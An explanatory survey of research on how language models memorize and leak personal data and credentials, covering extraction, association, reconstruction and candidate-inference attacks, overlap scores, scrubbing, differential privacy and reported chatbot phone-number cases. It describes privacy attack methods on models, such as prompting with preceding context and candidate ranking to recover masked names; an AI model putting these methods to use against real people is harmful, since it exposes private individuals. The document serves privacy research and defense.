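# How language models and code models leak personal information and credentials

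## What counts as a leak and how it is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on very large collections of web pages, books, email archives and source code. This training text contains names, phone numbers, email addresses and, in source code, passwords and access keys. Models sometimes output these strings to people who have never seen the original documents.

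Such a leak comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Data that a chatbot picks up from a user's open files, a web search or a connected account is a separate problem, even when the output looks the same. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of conversations in which people asked language models for code, found 111 conversations that contained real API secrets (strings that give a program access to an online service). In 84 of them the user had supplied the secret, so a reply that repeated it would not be evidence about the training data.

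### How a rare string ends up in the weights

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next in a document. It does this by minimizing the loss L = −Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where f is the probability the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the perfect solution would be to memorize what follows every prefix in the training set. No real model achieves this, and for ordinary prose, general patterns of grammar and fact lower the loss well enough. But a phone number has hardly any pattern, so the loss on its last digits can fall only if the weights store those particular digits.

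A string can abruptly become recoverable as the probability of each token rises. If a number takes up ten tokens and each has probability 0.5 given the ones before it, the model generates the whole number about once in a thousand tries. At 0.9 each, it does so about one time in three.

A language model can leak training text even if it barely overfits, meaning that it does only slightly better on its training text than on new text. Many researchers used to think that only overfit models leaked. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, leaked even though its training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. That average gap was small, but the model's loss on a few strings was abnormally low. Carlini and Tramèr's team did not determine why this happened with those strings and not others.

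A model is more likely to recall a passage when the passage is repeated in the training data, the model is larger, or the prompt matches more of the original context. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so the trends are more informative than the absolute rates. The models reproduced some passages that had only a few copies in the data, but rarely.

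Repetition within a single page can be enough for a model to memorize a string. The GPT-2 team found one training document that listed many web links, each a different number of times. The largest GPT-2 model produced every link they tested that occurred 33 times or more, and missed those that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest produced none unless the prompt included part of the link. The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Given the opening digits of pi, GPT-2 continued correctly for 25 digits. When the prompt put the words "pi is" before those digits, it continued correctly for 799.

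The same study made the leakage of personal data a research subject. It generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorization. One such sign was that GPT-2 gave the text a high probability even though an ordinary compression program could not shrink it much. Of the 1,800 samples checked by hand, 604 contained verbatim training text. Among these, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 gave contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later reported extracting over 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

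### Personal data and secrets

Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that identifies a person, either alone or in combination. A phone number is usually enough by itself. Gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population, according to a figure cited in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023). Researchers do not fully agree on which data identify a person alone. Lukas and colleagues include names, while the survey *Understanding PII Leakage in Large Language Models* (2025) lists names, like birth dates, among the data that identify only in combination. This affects leak counts because models can produce names by accident far more easily than phone numbers.

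A secret is a credential, such as an API key, an access token or a password. It is "hard-coded" when a programmer writes it directly into source code. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that secrets also appear in configuration files, test scripts, documentation and logs. Most secrets have a fixed format and a long random part, so plausible secrets are easy to recognize. A plausible secret is a generated string with the format and apparent randomness of a real credential, whether or not it is one.

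### Five ways to test for a leak

A model has memorized a training string if it retains the string and some input makes it output that string. Five tests for memorization differ in which input they use, and a result from one is weak evidence about the others. An invented example of a training string is "Please send the invoice to Jane Doe, whose number is 555-0142."

| Test | What the tester knows | What a success shows, if guessing is ruled out |
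|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The text that surrounded the number in the training data | The weights hold the number. A tester with that text often has the number already. |
| Association | Jane Doe's name, or other known facts about her | A stranger could use the model to look her up. |
| Extraction | Nothing about whose data the model holds | Training PII comes out with no prior knowledge, though perhaps with no sign of whom it concerns. |
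| Reconstruction | The sentence with the number masked, and no list of candidates | Masking the number in a published copy of the sentence would not protect her. |
| Candidate inference | The masked sentence and a list that contains the right number | The model gives the right number a higher probability than the alternatives. It might never output it unprompted. |

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) introduced the distinction between verbatim recall and association, and Lukas and colleagues defined the other three terms. Not all papers use these terms. For example, Carlini and Lee's team call a string "extractable" when it passes a test of what is called verbatim recall above.

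Extraction produces both real and invented strings, so testers score it in two ways. Precision is the share of collected items that are real, and recall is the share of the real items in the training data that the tester collected. If the training data hold 10,000 phone numbers and a tester collects 1,000 different ones, of which 300 are real, precision is 30% and recall is 3%. Low precision protects people to some extent, because whoever collects the numbers cannot tell which are real. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, asked three multilingual models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers, and fewer than 1% of the results were real.

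The usual score for reconstruction and candidate inference is accuracy, the share of masked items identified correctly. In candidate inference, the length of the list matters a great deal, because random guessing is right 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 10% of the time with ten.

Whether a string leaks also depends on the number of tries. If a string has probability q of coming out in a single try, it takes n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) tries to see it at least once with probability p. At q = 0.001, a 50% chance takes 693 tries. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, used this measure on a conventional model with 1.1 billion parameters that they had further trained on the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's correspondence. They gave the model the 100 tokens that came before each item and allowed 10,000 tries. Of 3,000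 email addresses, 213 had at least a 50% chance of being recovered, and 139 had at least a 99% chance. For phone numbers, the counts were 5 and 3. With 10,000 tries, an address counts as memorized at the 50% level even if it appears only once in about 14,400 tries. That standard is sensible for an audit but is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see.

### Learned or guessed

In all five tests, a model can produce a correct output without having memorized it. Suppose a company gives every employee an address of the form first.last@company. Anyone who knows the name and the company can work out the address, and so can a model that was never trained on it. Even someone who doesn't know the format has a fair chance of guessing correctly, because there are perhaps ten common ways to turn a name into an address. A correct address of this kind is almost worthless as evidence of memorization,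 so Huang, Shao and Chang left Enron's own addresses out of their test.

Luo, Chen and colleagues measure how much of the target a prompt already reveals. They take the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the target share and divide it by the length of the target. If a prompt contains a fax number that matches the first nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9 and the model has only one digit left to guess. In verbatim recall tests on the largest model they studied, the email addresses it reproduced correctly had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it did not. For many of the phone numbers it reproduced correctly, the prompt already revealed most of the digits.

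Luo and Chen's team conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk. They are right that high-overlap successes prove little, but those successes do not rule out memorization. A model may well have memorized a first.last address that it could also have produced from the name, and a test that counts only low-overlap cases will miss it.

Random keys, by contrast, are almost impossible to guess. An access key ID for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, consists of a fixed four-letter prefix and 16 further characters. If each of the 16 can be any capital letter or digit, there are 36¹⁶ possibilities, or about 8 × 10²⁴. Even if a billion real IDs existed, a guess would match one of them with a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵, and a million guesses would have about a one-in-eight-billion chance of producing a single match. If the issuer draws the characters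 at random, these odds hold even though a model's guesses are far from uniform, because every guess made without information about the key is equally unlikely to be right.

AWS does not draw all 16 characters at random. Sivakumaran, in *A bitwise analysis of AWS access key identifiers*, reports that the IDs use an alphabet of only 32 characters, which reduces the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and that newer IDs encode the customer's account number. Someone who knew the account number would still have about 550 billion possible IDs to guess from, of which at most 10,000 would be valid, so each guess would have at most a one in 55 million chance of being right. The figure of 36¹⁶ is therefore an upper bound, but a model that produces a random-looking ID matching an existing one still almost certainly learned it.

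A matching AWS access key ID is not necessarily a harmful leak, because the ID works like a username and opens nothing without the separate secret access key that AWS issues with it. The match may also be a sample. AWS prints an example ID and an example secret key in its documentation, and programmers can copy them into tutorials and test files. A model that outputs the sample has memorized a string, but this harms no one. Placeholders can also be mistaken for memorized keys. A row of sixteen X's fits the format and will match something in public code, but a model can produce it without having memorized any key. The odds above therefore apply only to strings that look random.

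### Three checks, and what each can miss

The first way to separate learning from guessing is to repeat the test on held-out data, which is PII of the same kind that was not in the training set. If the model does as well on unseen addresses as on training addresses, it is guessing. Luo, Chen and colleagues found that when the overlap was high, the model also produced unseen PII correctly, and that the probability of the correct string rose with overlap in much the same way for seen and unseen PII. Because the test compares groups, it cannot show whether the model learned any one address. The held-out data must also resemble the training data. Luo, Yu and colleagues found that the model gave Enron emails higher probabilities than an unrelated collection of spam, and they interpreted the gap as memorization. Some of it probably is, but a model trained on one company's emails would also predict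 that company's style better than spam, even if it had stored no particular message.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller and often private dataset. Researchers can run the same test on the model from before fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues discard every item that this earlier model produces or predicts correctly, and argue that the remaining items must come from the private data. They concede that this can under-count leaks. It discards a private fact about a famous person because the earlier model could already produce the name, and it discards a private citizen who shares a film star's name for the same reason. The check can also over-count, because fine-tuning may teach a model a company's address format. The model can then construct addresses that the earlier model could not, even though those addresses were not in its training data.

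A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with, so Carlini and Lee's team gave the GPT-Neo prompts to GPT-2, a model trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The 6% is a rough estimate of how many passages any competent model could predict without training on them. It may be slightly too high because both collections came largely from the internet and could overlap.

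The remaining check is to search public sources for the string. The GPT-2 team used Google. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of credentials in code assistants, used the search tool of the code-hosting site GitHub. A match is strong evidence that the model learned a random key, as explained above, but for a guessable address it shows only that the address exists. A failed search does not rule out that the string came from the training data, because the source may be private or may have disappeared. Some of the text that GPT-2 reproduced was no longer on the pages it came from. GitHub's tool leaves out older versions and side branches of each project, so a count based on it is a lower bound.

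Searching the training data itself would avoid most of these problems. For the GPT-2 study, OpenAI compared all 1,800 samples with the original dataset. The comparison was approximate because it looked for three-token fragments close together, which could produce false matches. Outsiders who test commercial code assistants usually have no access to the training data and have to use public code as a substitute.

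## Email addresses and phone numbers from pretrained models

Outsiders can check a model's output against its training data when the developer publishes that data. The research group EleutherAI trained its GPT-Neo models on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes the Enron emails. Huang and colleagues used these models to compare verbatim recall of email addresses with association, which means retrieving an address from its owner's name.

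### Recall from context and lookup by name

The researchers matched addresses in the Enron emails with their owners' names. They left out Enron's own guessable addresses and kept 3,238 pairs. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each model generated 100 tokens, always using the most probable next token, and the first email address in that output counted as its answer.

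The largest model produced 285 addresses correctly, or 8.80%, when given the 200 tokens that came before each address in the training data. Its rate was 5.47% with 50 tokens, and the smallest model's was 1.11% even with 200. Only 42 of the 285 addresses didn't follow a standard pattern for turning a name into an address. The other 243 are weaker evidence of memorization because a model can build "first.last" from a name, but it still has to supply the right domain (the part after the @ sign) unless the context already contains it.

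Prompts built on a name did much worse. The team wrote four, and three of them, including a plain statement of the person's email address for the model to complete, never got more than one address right. The fourth imitated the header that email programs put above a quoted message, and the largest model got 40 addresses right with it, or 1.24%. The team took this format from the training data, and their own definition of association does not strictly allow that, but the format is common enough that a stranger could think of it.

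Huang's team tested whether the model was guessing by trying the same prompt on an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data. Accuracy fell to 0.19%, or about six addresses. The drop from 40 correct addresses to six is too large to be luck, so the model had probably learned some of the 40. If the unseen addresses belonged to rarer domains, that could explain part of the gap.

The team concluded that the models memorize well but associate poorly, based mainly on a comparison of two of the four prompts. One was the header prompt. The other contained the same name in the same format but lacked the header's opening line, and the largest model got no address right with it. Both prompts identified the person equally well, so a model that had linked the name to the address should have done about as well with either. The extra line seems to have helped because it matched more of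 the memorized text. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a model may hold a link that only certain wordings bring out, just as GPT-2 recited far more of pi after the words "pi is".

The models were much more accurate when the prompt included the email domain. Given five examples of other people's names and addresses at the same domain, the largest model got 37.06% of addresses right. A simple rule that built addresses from names got 46.85% right with the same examples. All but 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers followed a standard pattern. Someone who knows where a person works is better off using the rule than the model. The only exception was a test that gave the domain but no examples, in which the middle-sized model got 16.55% right and the rule got 15.75%.

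Huang and colleagues called the models "relatively safe", and warned that larger ones might not be.

### How much the prompt gives away

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo and colleagues challenge results like these with the overlap score described earlier. As a formula, it is

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|,

where p is the prompt, s is the target and LCS is the length of their longest shared run of characters. They first remove capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores in proportion to length.

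Suppose a prompt mentions "Jane Doe at Fernbrook" and the target is jane.doe@fernbrook.example. The prompt contains both "janedoe" and "fernbrook", so the overlap is 1, and a correct answer is not evidence of memorization. If the target is jd4471@fernbrook.example, the longest run that the prompt shares with "jd4471" is one of its six characters. The prompt still contains all nine characters of "fernbrook", so the overlap is (1 + 9) / 15, or 0.67.

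The team tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on about 48,750 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number in 32 languages. These came from mC4, the public web collection the models were trained on. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.85 for the phone numbers it got right and 0.18 for those it missed. When the team counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero.

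Lookup by name worked even less often. With the best prompt template in each person's own language, the largest model produced 55 correct email addresses, or about one in 900. About 80% of these were Gmail addresses, most of them similar to the owner's name. The model also produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, but in each case the prompt included an email address that already contained the digits.

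When asked for lists of phone numbers, the largest model produced 2,074 that were in the training data, which was only 0.28% of the numbers it listed. Chance could explain this rate. If a country has 100 million possible numbers and 300,000 of them are in the training data, a number picked at random will be in the training data 0.3% of the time.

Luo's team ran eight membership tests, which use the probabilities a model assigns to a passage to judge whether the passage was in the model's training data. The usual score is the chance that a test ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. On passages containing email addresses, nearly all scores fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

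A score like that cannot rule out a small number of memorized passages. If a model had memorized 1% of the passages so thoroughly that a test always spotted them, and the test guessed on the rest, its score would be only 0.505. A more informative measure is the share of training passages the tests catch when they are set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen passages. That share was between 1.3% and 1.7% on average, compared with 1% for guessing and about 2% in the example with 1% memorized. The share of passages memorized thoroughly enough for these tests to detect was therefore probably well below 1%.

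### What the overlap score misses

A cutoff on the overlap score can exclude addresses that are almost impossible to guess. In the example above, the jd4471 address scores 0.67 because the company's name is in the prompt and the long, known domain outweighs the short, unpredictable user name. A cutoff of 0.5 would exclude this address, even though nobody could derive "jd4471" from "Jane Doe" and a model that produced it would almost certainly have learned it. A separate cutoff for the part before the @ sign would fix this particular problem.

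Even with the combined score, a few successes had low overlap. The largest model reproduced a Belarusian email address with an overlap of 0, an English phone number with 0.20 and a Swedish phone number with 0.33. Such recoveries were rare, with three cases out of 645.

The two studies also had different results on unseen data. At any level of overlap, Luo's models did almost as well on 16,826 unseen items as on training items, whereas Huang's team found a gap of more than six to one. Repetition may explain the difference. Email threads quote earlier messages, headers included, so one address can occur many times in the Enron collection, while an address on an ordinary web page may occur only once or twice. Luo's team report that their conclusion holds for GPT-J, an EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters, on the Enron emails. But overlap alone cannot easily account for Huang's gap, since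 the same prompt contained the same kind of information about both groups.

Both studies used models that are small by 2026 standards, so their percentages aren't reliable estimates for current chatbots.

### Studies that found more

In *PII-Scope* (2024), Nakka and colleagues found that repeated and varied queries increased the amount of PII they extracted from a pretrained model by up to five times. Single-query results like Huang's therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could get. But five times a very small rate is still small, and each extra query can add wrong answers as well as right ones.

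The 2023 study *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes a method that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and output raw text. Nasr and colleagues found memorized PII in 16.9% of the outputs they tested. This result is very different from Luo's lists of contact details, probably partly because the requests were different. A model asked for a list of phone numbers can invent them, whereas a model reproducing a memorized page will include whatever contact details were on it. OpenAI has long since replaced the model in that study, so the figure is not a guide to current chatbots.

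In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that had memorized an item of personal information from an English page would also output it when prompted in another language. They took English web passages from the Pile that contained 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They gave seven models the 200 tokens before each item, first in English and then in machine translations into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the number of exact matches for four of the models.

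| Model | Emails, English prompt | Emails, French prompt | Phone numbers, English prompt | Phone numbers, French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 442 | 70 | 256 | 4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

With English prompts, GPT-J reproduced 15.5% of the email addresses and 16.5% of the phone numbers. The phone number rate is about 70 times what Luo's team found with a model twice the size. Nazare's team counted every exact match regardless of how much the prompt revealed, so Luo's objection applies to these figures too.

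The translations offer a rough check on that objection, although the team did not design them for it. Digits look the same in French, so if GPT-J had been completing phone numbers from similar ones in the prompt, it should have kept doing so after translation. Instead, its correct answers fell from 495 to 18, even though it still produced a phone number for about half of the French prompts. Most of the 495 therefore seem to have depended on the original English wording, as would be expected if GPT-J had memorized the text. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-J learned mainly from English and may also be worse at copying from a French passage.

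Llama and Qwen, which are multilingual, still gave many more of the answers after the passages were translated. Nazare and colleagues attribute this to internal representations that the languages share, and found that these models processed an English passage and its translation most similarly in their middle layers. Copying is a possible explanation here too, because names and digits carry over into the translation. The developers of Llama and Qwen have not confirmed that they trained on these passages. The translations were probably new to the models, because the team searched the web for 200 translations for each type of data and found no exact match.

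For the multilingual models, rewording the prompt reduced recovery more than translating it did. Paraphrasing the English passages cut the number of recovered email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third of the original count, and paraphrasing in another language cut it to about a tenth. Consistent with Huang's conclusion, someone who has the original passage can recover a good deal, in several languages, but someone who knows only roughly what it was about can recover much less. Developers who test a privacy filter only in English may miss leaks in other languages.

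### Phone numbers from chatbots

In May 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots were giving out real people's phone numbers, following an article by the journalist Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review* on May 13. Gizmodo's summary of the article (2026) describes a software developer in Israel who began to receive customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. According to a notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the article also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

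These accounts do not establish that the numbers came from the models' weights. Gizmodo presented the use of personal data in training as an assumption. The chatbots could also have found the numbers by searching the web.

In November 2026, *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from people trying to reach businesses, including an online pharmacy, a clinic and a bicycle shop. Where he could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, and once it was ChatGPT.

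*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that the engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. The AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the chatbots may be picking up numbers that web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number without any such record, since they produce some digit sequences more often than others. Google also told *El País* that the cause might be a hallucination, or invented answer, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

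A model can easily invent a phone number that belongs to someone. If half the numbers in a country's mobile range are in use, about half the numbers a model makes up in that range will be real. But invention doesn't readily explain why two companies' chatbots gave out the same number. Unless its digits follow an especially common pattern, a shared source seems more likely, either a web page that both systems searched or text that both models learned from. The empty search result is slight evidence against a live web page, but the training data could have included an old business directory that has since gone offline. The match is still only weak evidence of a shared source, because there is just one known case involving ChatGPT.

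Asking the same questions many times with web search switched off would test whether the models can produce the number from their weights alone. Even if they can, showing that they learned it rather than made it up would require finding it in the training data, which Google and OpenAI do not publish.

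## Leaks from fine-tuned models, and what scrubbing and differential privacy prevent

Companies, hospitals and law firms fine-tune public models on their own emails and case files. Much of the personal data in these records was never on the web, so a leak can reveal information that nobody could have found there. Nakka and colleagues found in *PII-Scope* that fine-tuned models also leak more than pretrained ones.

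Lukas and colleagues measured these leaks in GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned on three collections: about 118,000 passages from European Court of Human Rights cases, the Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of health-care facilities. Their main results concern people's names, excluding any that the original GPT-2 could already produce. Unless otherwise noted, their figures below are for the court cases and GPT-2-Large (774 million parameters).

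### What came out of the models

To test extraction, the team generated 15,000 passages from an empty prompt and searched them with a tagger, a program that finds names and other PII in text. They recovered 23% of the names in the training data, and 30% of the names the tagger found were in that data. This second figure, the precision, was 50% over the first 500,000 tokens and fell as they generated more. They recovered a smaller share of the names in the health-care reviews (14%) and the Enron emails (7%).

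Some of these hits may be coincidences that the comparison with the original GPT-2 did not filter out. The names in the court cases include initials such as "J.D.", and a model that has learned to write initials will match a few by chance.

Names leaked roughly in proportion to how often they occurred in the training data, although some that occurred only once also leaked.

The team's reconstruction attack fills in a masked name in three steps:

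1. A public language model fills in any other masks in the sentence.
2. The fine-tuned model continues the text before the target mask many times, and the tagger collects 64 candidate names from the results.
3. The attacker puts each candidate into the sentence and picks the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)), so a perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it cannot use the words after a masked name when it generates candidates. The last step does use them, because it scores the whole sentence. If the name is followed by "and her husband", for example, a man's name gets a higher perplexity.

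This attack identified 18% of the masked names, compared with 6% for an older method that took the most likely continuation. Its main weakness was finding candidates. In the Enron emails, the right name was often missing from the candidates, but when it was included, the attack picked it about 70% of the time.

Candidate inference removes that weakness because the attacker chooses from a list that always includes the right name. The attacker chose correctly 70% of the time from 100 names and 51% from 500.

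The team repeated the tests on models with two defenses. Scrubbing masks PII in the training text, and differential privacy (DP) adds noise during training.

| Test on court cases | No defense | DP | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction, precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Candidate inference from 100 names | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
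| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9, or 14 with generated PII masked | 14 | 16 | 16 |

### What scrubbing misses

To scrub training data, a developer runs a tagger over each record, replaces everything it recognizes as PII with a mask, and trains the model on the masked text. Lukas's team masked 21 kinds of item, including names, dates, places, organizations and sums of money. A milder version replaces each name with a label such as "NAME", or with a pseudonym that stays the same throughout. This keeps more of the text's meaning, but a consistent pseudonym lets an attacker link all the sentences about one person.

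The zeros in the table show that scrubbing stops leaks of the PII that the tagger recognizes, and the 1% for candidate inference is what guessing would achieve. The results don't measure leaks of other PII, because the team used the same tagger to mask the training data and to count the leaks. If the tagger failed to recognize an unusual name, that name stayed in the training text and was missing from the list of names to look for, so the model could have output it repeatedly without affecting the score.

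Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They base their conclusion that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leaks on the known error rates of taggers. In a study they cite, a modern tagger found 97% of names and 80% of care-unit numbers in clinical records. At those rates, it would miss 300 of 10,000 mentions of names and 2,000 of 10,000 care-unit numbers.

The risk is higher for people mentioned repeatedly. If the tagger misses 3% of mentions independently, a person mentioned ten times has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of being missed at least once. Real misses are correlated, because a tagger that misses an unusual surname once tends to miss it every time. Fewer people would then be exposed, but more mentions of each would remain in the data, and models leak repeated names more often.

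If a model output the names that scrubbing missed at the undefended model's 23% recall, 300 missed names would lead to about 70 leaked names. That rate may not hold for a model trained on text in which most names were masked.

Researchers can see what a PII tagger misses by testing it on invented personal details, because they know exactly what they added. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, added such details to medical and legal conversations and ran Presidio, a widely used open-source tagger, on them. Presidio left nearly half of the location mentions unmasked. It did better on email addresses, which have a fixed format, but sometimes missed street addresses and postal codes. It also masked medication quantities because they looked like dates.

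Scrubbing also does little to hide whether a record was in the training data. If the data consists of cancer patients' records, knowing that someone's record was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis. A membership test scored 0.96 on the undefended model, 0.82 after scrubbing, and 0.5 with differential privacy, which is no better than guessing.

### What differential privacy guarantees

DP limits how much any one record can change the trained model. At each training step, the algorithm caps the influence of each example on the weights and then adds random noise. The formal guarantee is

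Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ,

where M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and O is any set of possible outcomes, such as all models that output a certain phone number. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which Lukas's team set to one divided by the number of records.

They used ε = 8, similar to the values that Apple and Google have used in products. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the guarantee allows adding a record to make an outcome up to 2,981 times as likely. How much this protects a record depends on how hard the data is to guess. An attacker who picks from 100 names is right 1% of the time without the record, and 2,981 times 1% is far more than 100%, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the attacker's accuracy. The 8% accuracy in the table therefore applies only to these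 models and attacks, and a better attack could exceed it.

The same guarantee is strong for a random ten-digit phone number that occurs in a single record. If the model is trained without that record, one guess has a one in 10 billion chance of being right. If the record is included, the chance is at most about one in 114,000, and nearly all of that bound comes from δ. This fits the team's results on the Enron emails, where the DP model never produced a real phone number. It did produce real email addresses, which tend to resemble their owners' names.

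DP protects a person who contributed a record better than someone mentioned in many records. Suppose five employees each write an email that mentions Jane Doe's illness. Removing any one email would barely change the model, so DP can hide whether a particular employee's email was in the data. But the model can still learn about Jane Doe from the other four. Information that appears in k records has an effective epsilon of kε. With two records at ε = 8, the permitted ratio is about 8.9 million.

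In the court data, each record was a single numbered fact from a case, so a defendant named in ten facts appeared in ten records. Differential privacy reduced leakage about tenfold, and the models trained with it never produced names that occurred only once. The 3% that still leaked were repeated names, as the theory would predict, perhaps along with some initials the models produced by chance.

A developer could, in principle, fix the problem by defining a record as everything about one person. But that requires knowing which documents mention whom, which taggers already struggle to determine.

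### What the defenses cost

The undefended model had the best perplexity, at 9, compared with 14 for DP and 16 for scrubbing. Much of its advantage came from predicting names and other PII, which a private service should not output anyway. When the team masked the PII that the undefended model generated, its perplexity rose to 14, equal to DP's and 2 points better than scrubbing's. Combining DP and scrubbing gave the lowest leakage, at the same perplexity as scrubbing alone.

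Perplexity can also barely change when a model becomes much less useful. In Furukawa and Oprea's study, scrubbing raised perplexity on the medical data only from 2.37 to 2.47. But the models trained on scrubbed text had learned to write masks, even when a user supplied personal details and asked for an email that included them. Only 64.3% of their replies to such medical requests and 84.8% of their replies to legal ones were free of masks. The models trained on unscrubbed text wrote no masks in their replies.

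### Personal data that the model only reads

In the Lukas study, GPT-2 learned to reproduce whole documents, including names. Many fine-tuned models have a narrower task, such as assigning a patient's file to a category. In that case, the names are in the input but not in the text the model learns to write.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether such names leak. They fine-tuned models to classify about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, extract structured data from 2,553 pathology reports, and write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge letters, with any PII in the plans masked. The reports and letters came from two private collections from a Munich hospital. The team then gave the models 50 tokens of context and tested whether they recalled the names verbatim.

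On the financial documents, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reproduced 10.0% of the PII before fine-tuning and 11.3% after. Most of its correct answers therefore did not depend on fine-tuning, and the dataset contains repetitive placeholders such as "John Doe". Extraction rates differed by 2 to 4 percentage points between languages and were higher for English and Spanish than for German, Italian and Swedish.

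In the hospital data, this test recovered no names from the pathology reports and about one from the discharge letters. The team also tried a stronger test on the discharge letters, supplying the initial of each name. The table compares the original model with the fine-tuned versions, whose figures are averages over three to five training runs.

| Model, tested on discharge letters | Correct names | Different names | Task score |
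|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 15 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned, no defense | 46 | 14 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned with DP | 27 | 13 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearning | 29 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned, then preference training | 31 | 13 | 0.72 |

Unlearning trains the finished model to give chosen PII a lower probability. Preference training uses pairs of passages to train the model to favor the one with the PII masked. A variant that mixed unlearning into fine-tuning backfired. When prompted with only the preceding text, that model produced 17 different names a total of 2,006 times.

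Szep and colleagues conclude that much room for improvement remains, since even the best methods cut direct memorization by only about 40%. The original model's score suggests a more favorable reading. That model had almost certainly never seen these private letters, so its 25 correct names were guesses, perhaps helped by clues in the surrounding text. DP cut the count from 46 to 27, which is close to the level of guessing and left little for any defense to remove. The undefended average of 46 is also uncertain, since one run produced 91 correct names and the other four produced between 29 and 36.

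The same caution applies to the team's finding that larger models reproduced more names from the letters, which it took as a sign that scale increases memorization. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters was probably just better at guessing, since without the first-letter hint it got 51 names right before fine-tuning and 40 after. Furukawa and Oprea subtracted the original model's successes and still found an effect of size. Fine-tuning changed the share of email addresses that a model got right within five guesses by −0.6 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, +4.8 with 7 billion and +13.8 with 14 billion.

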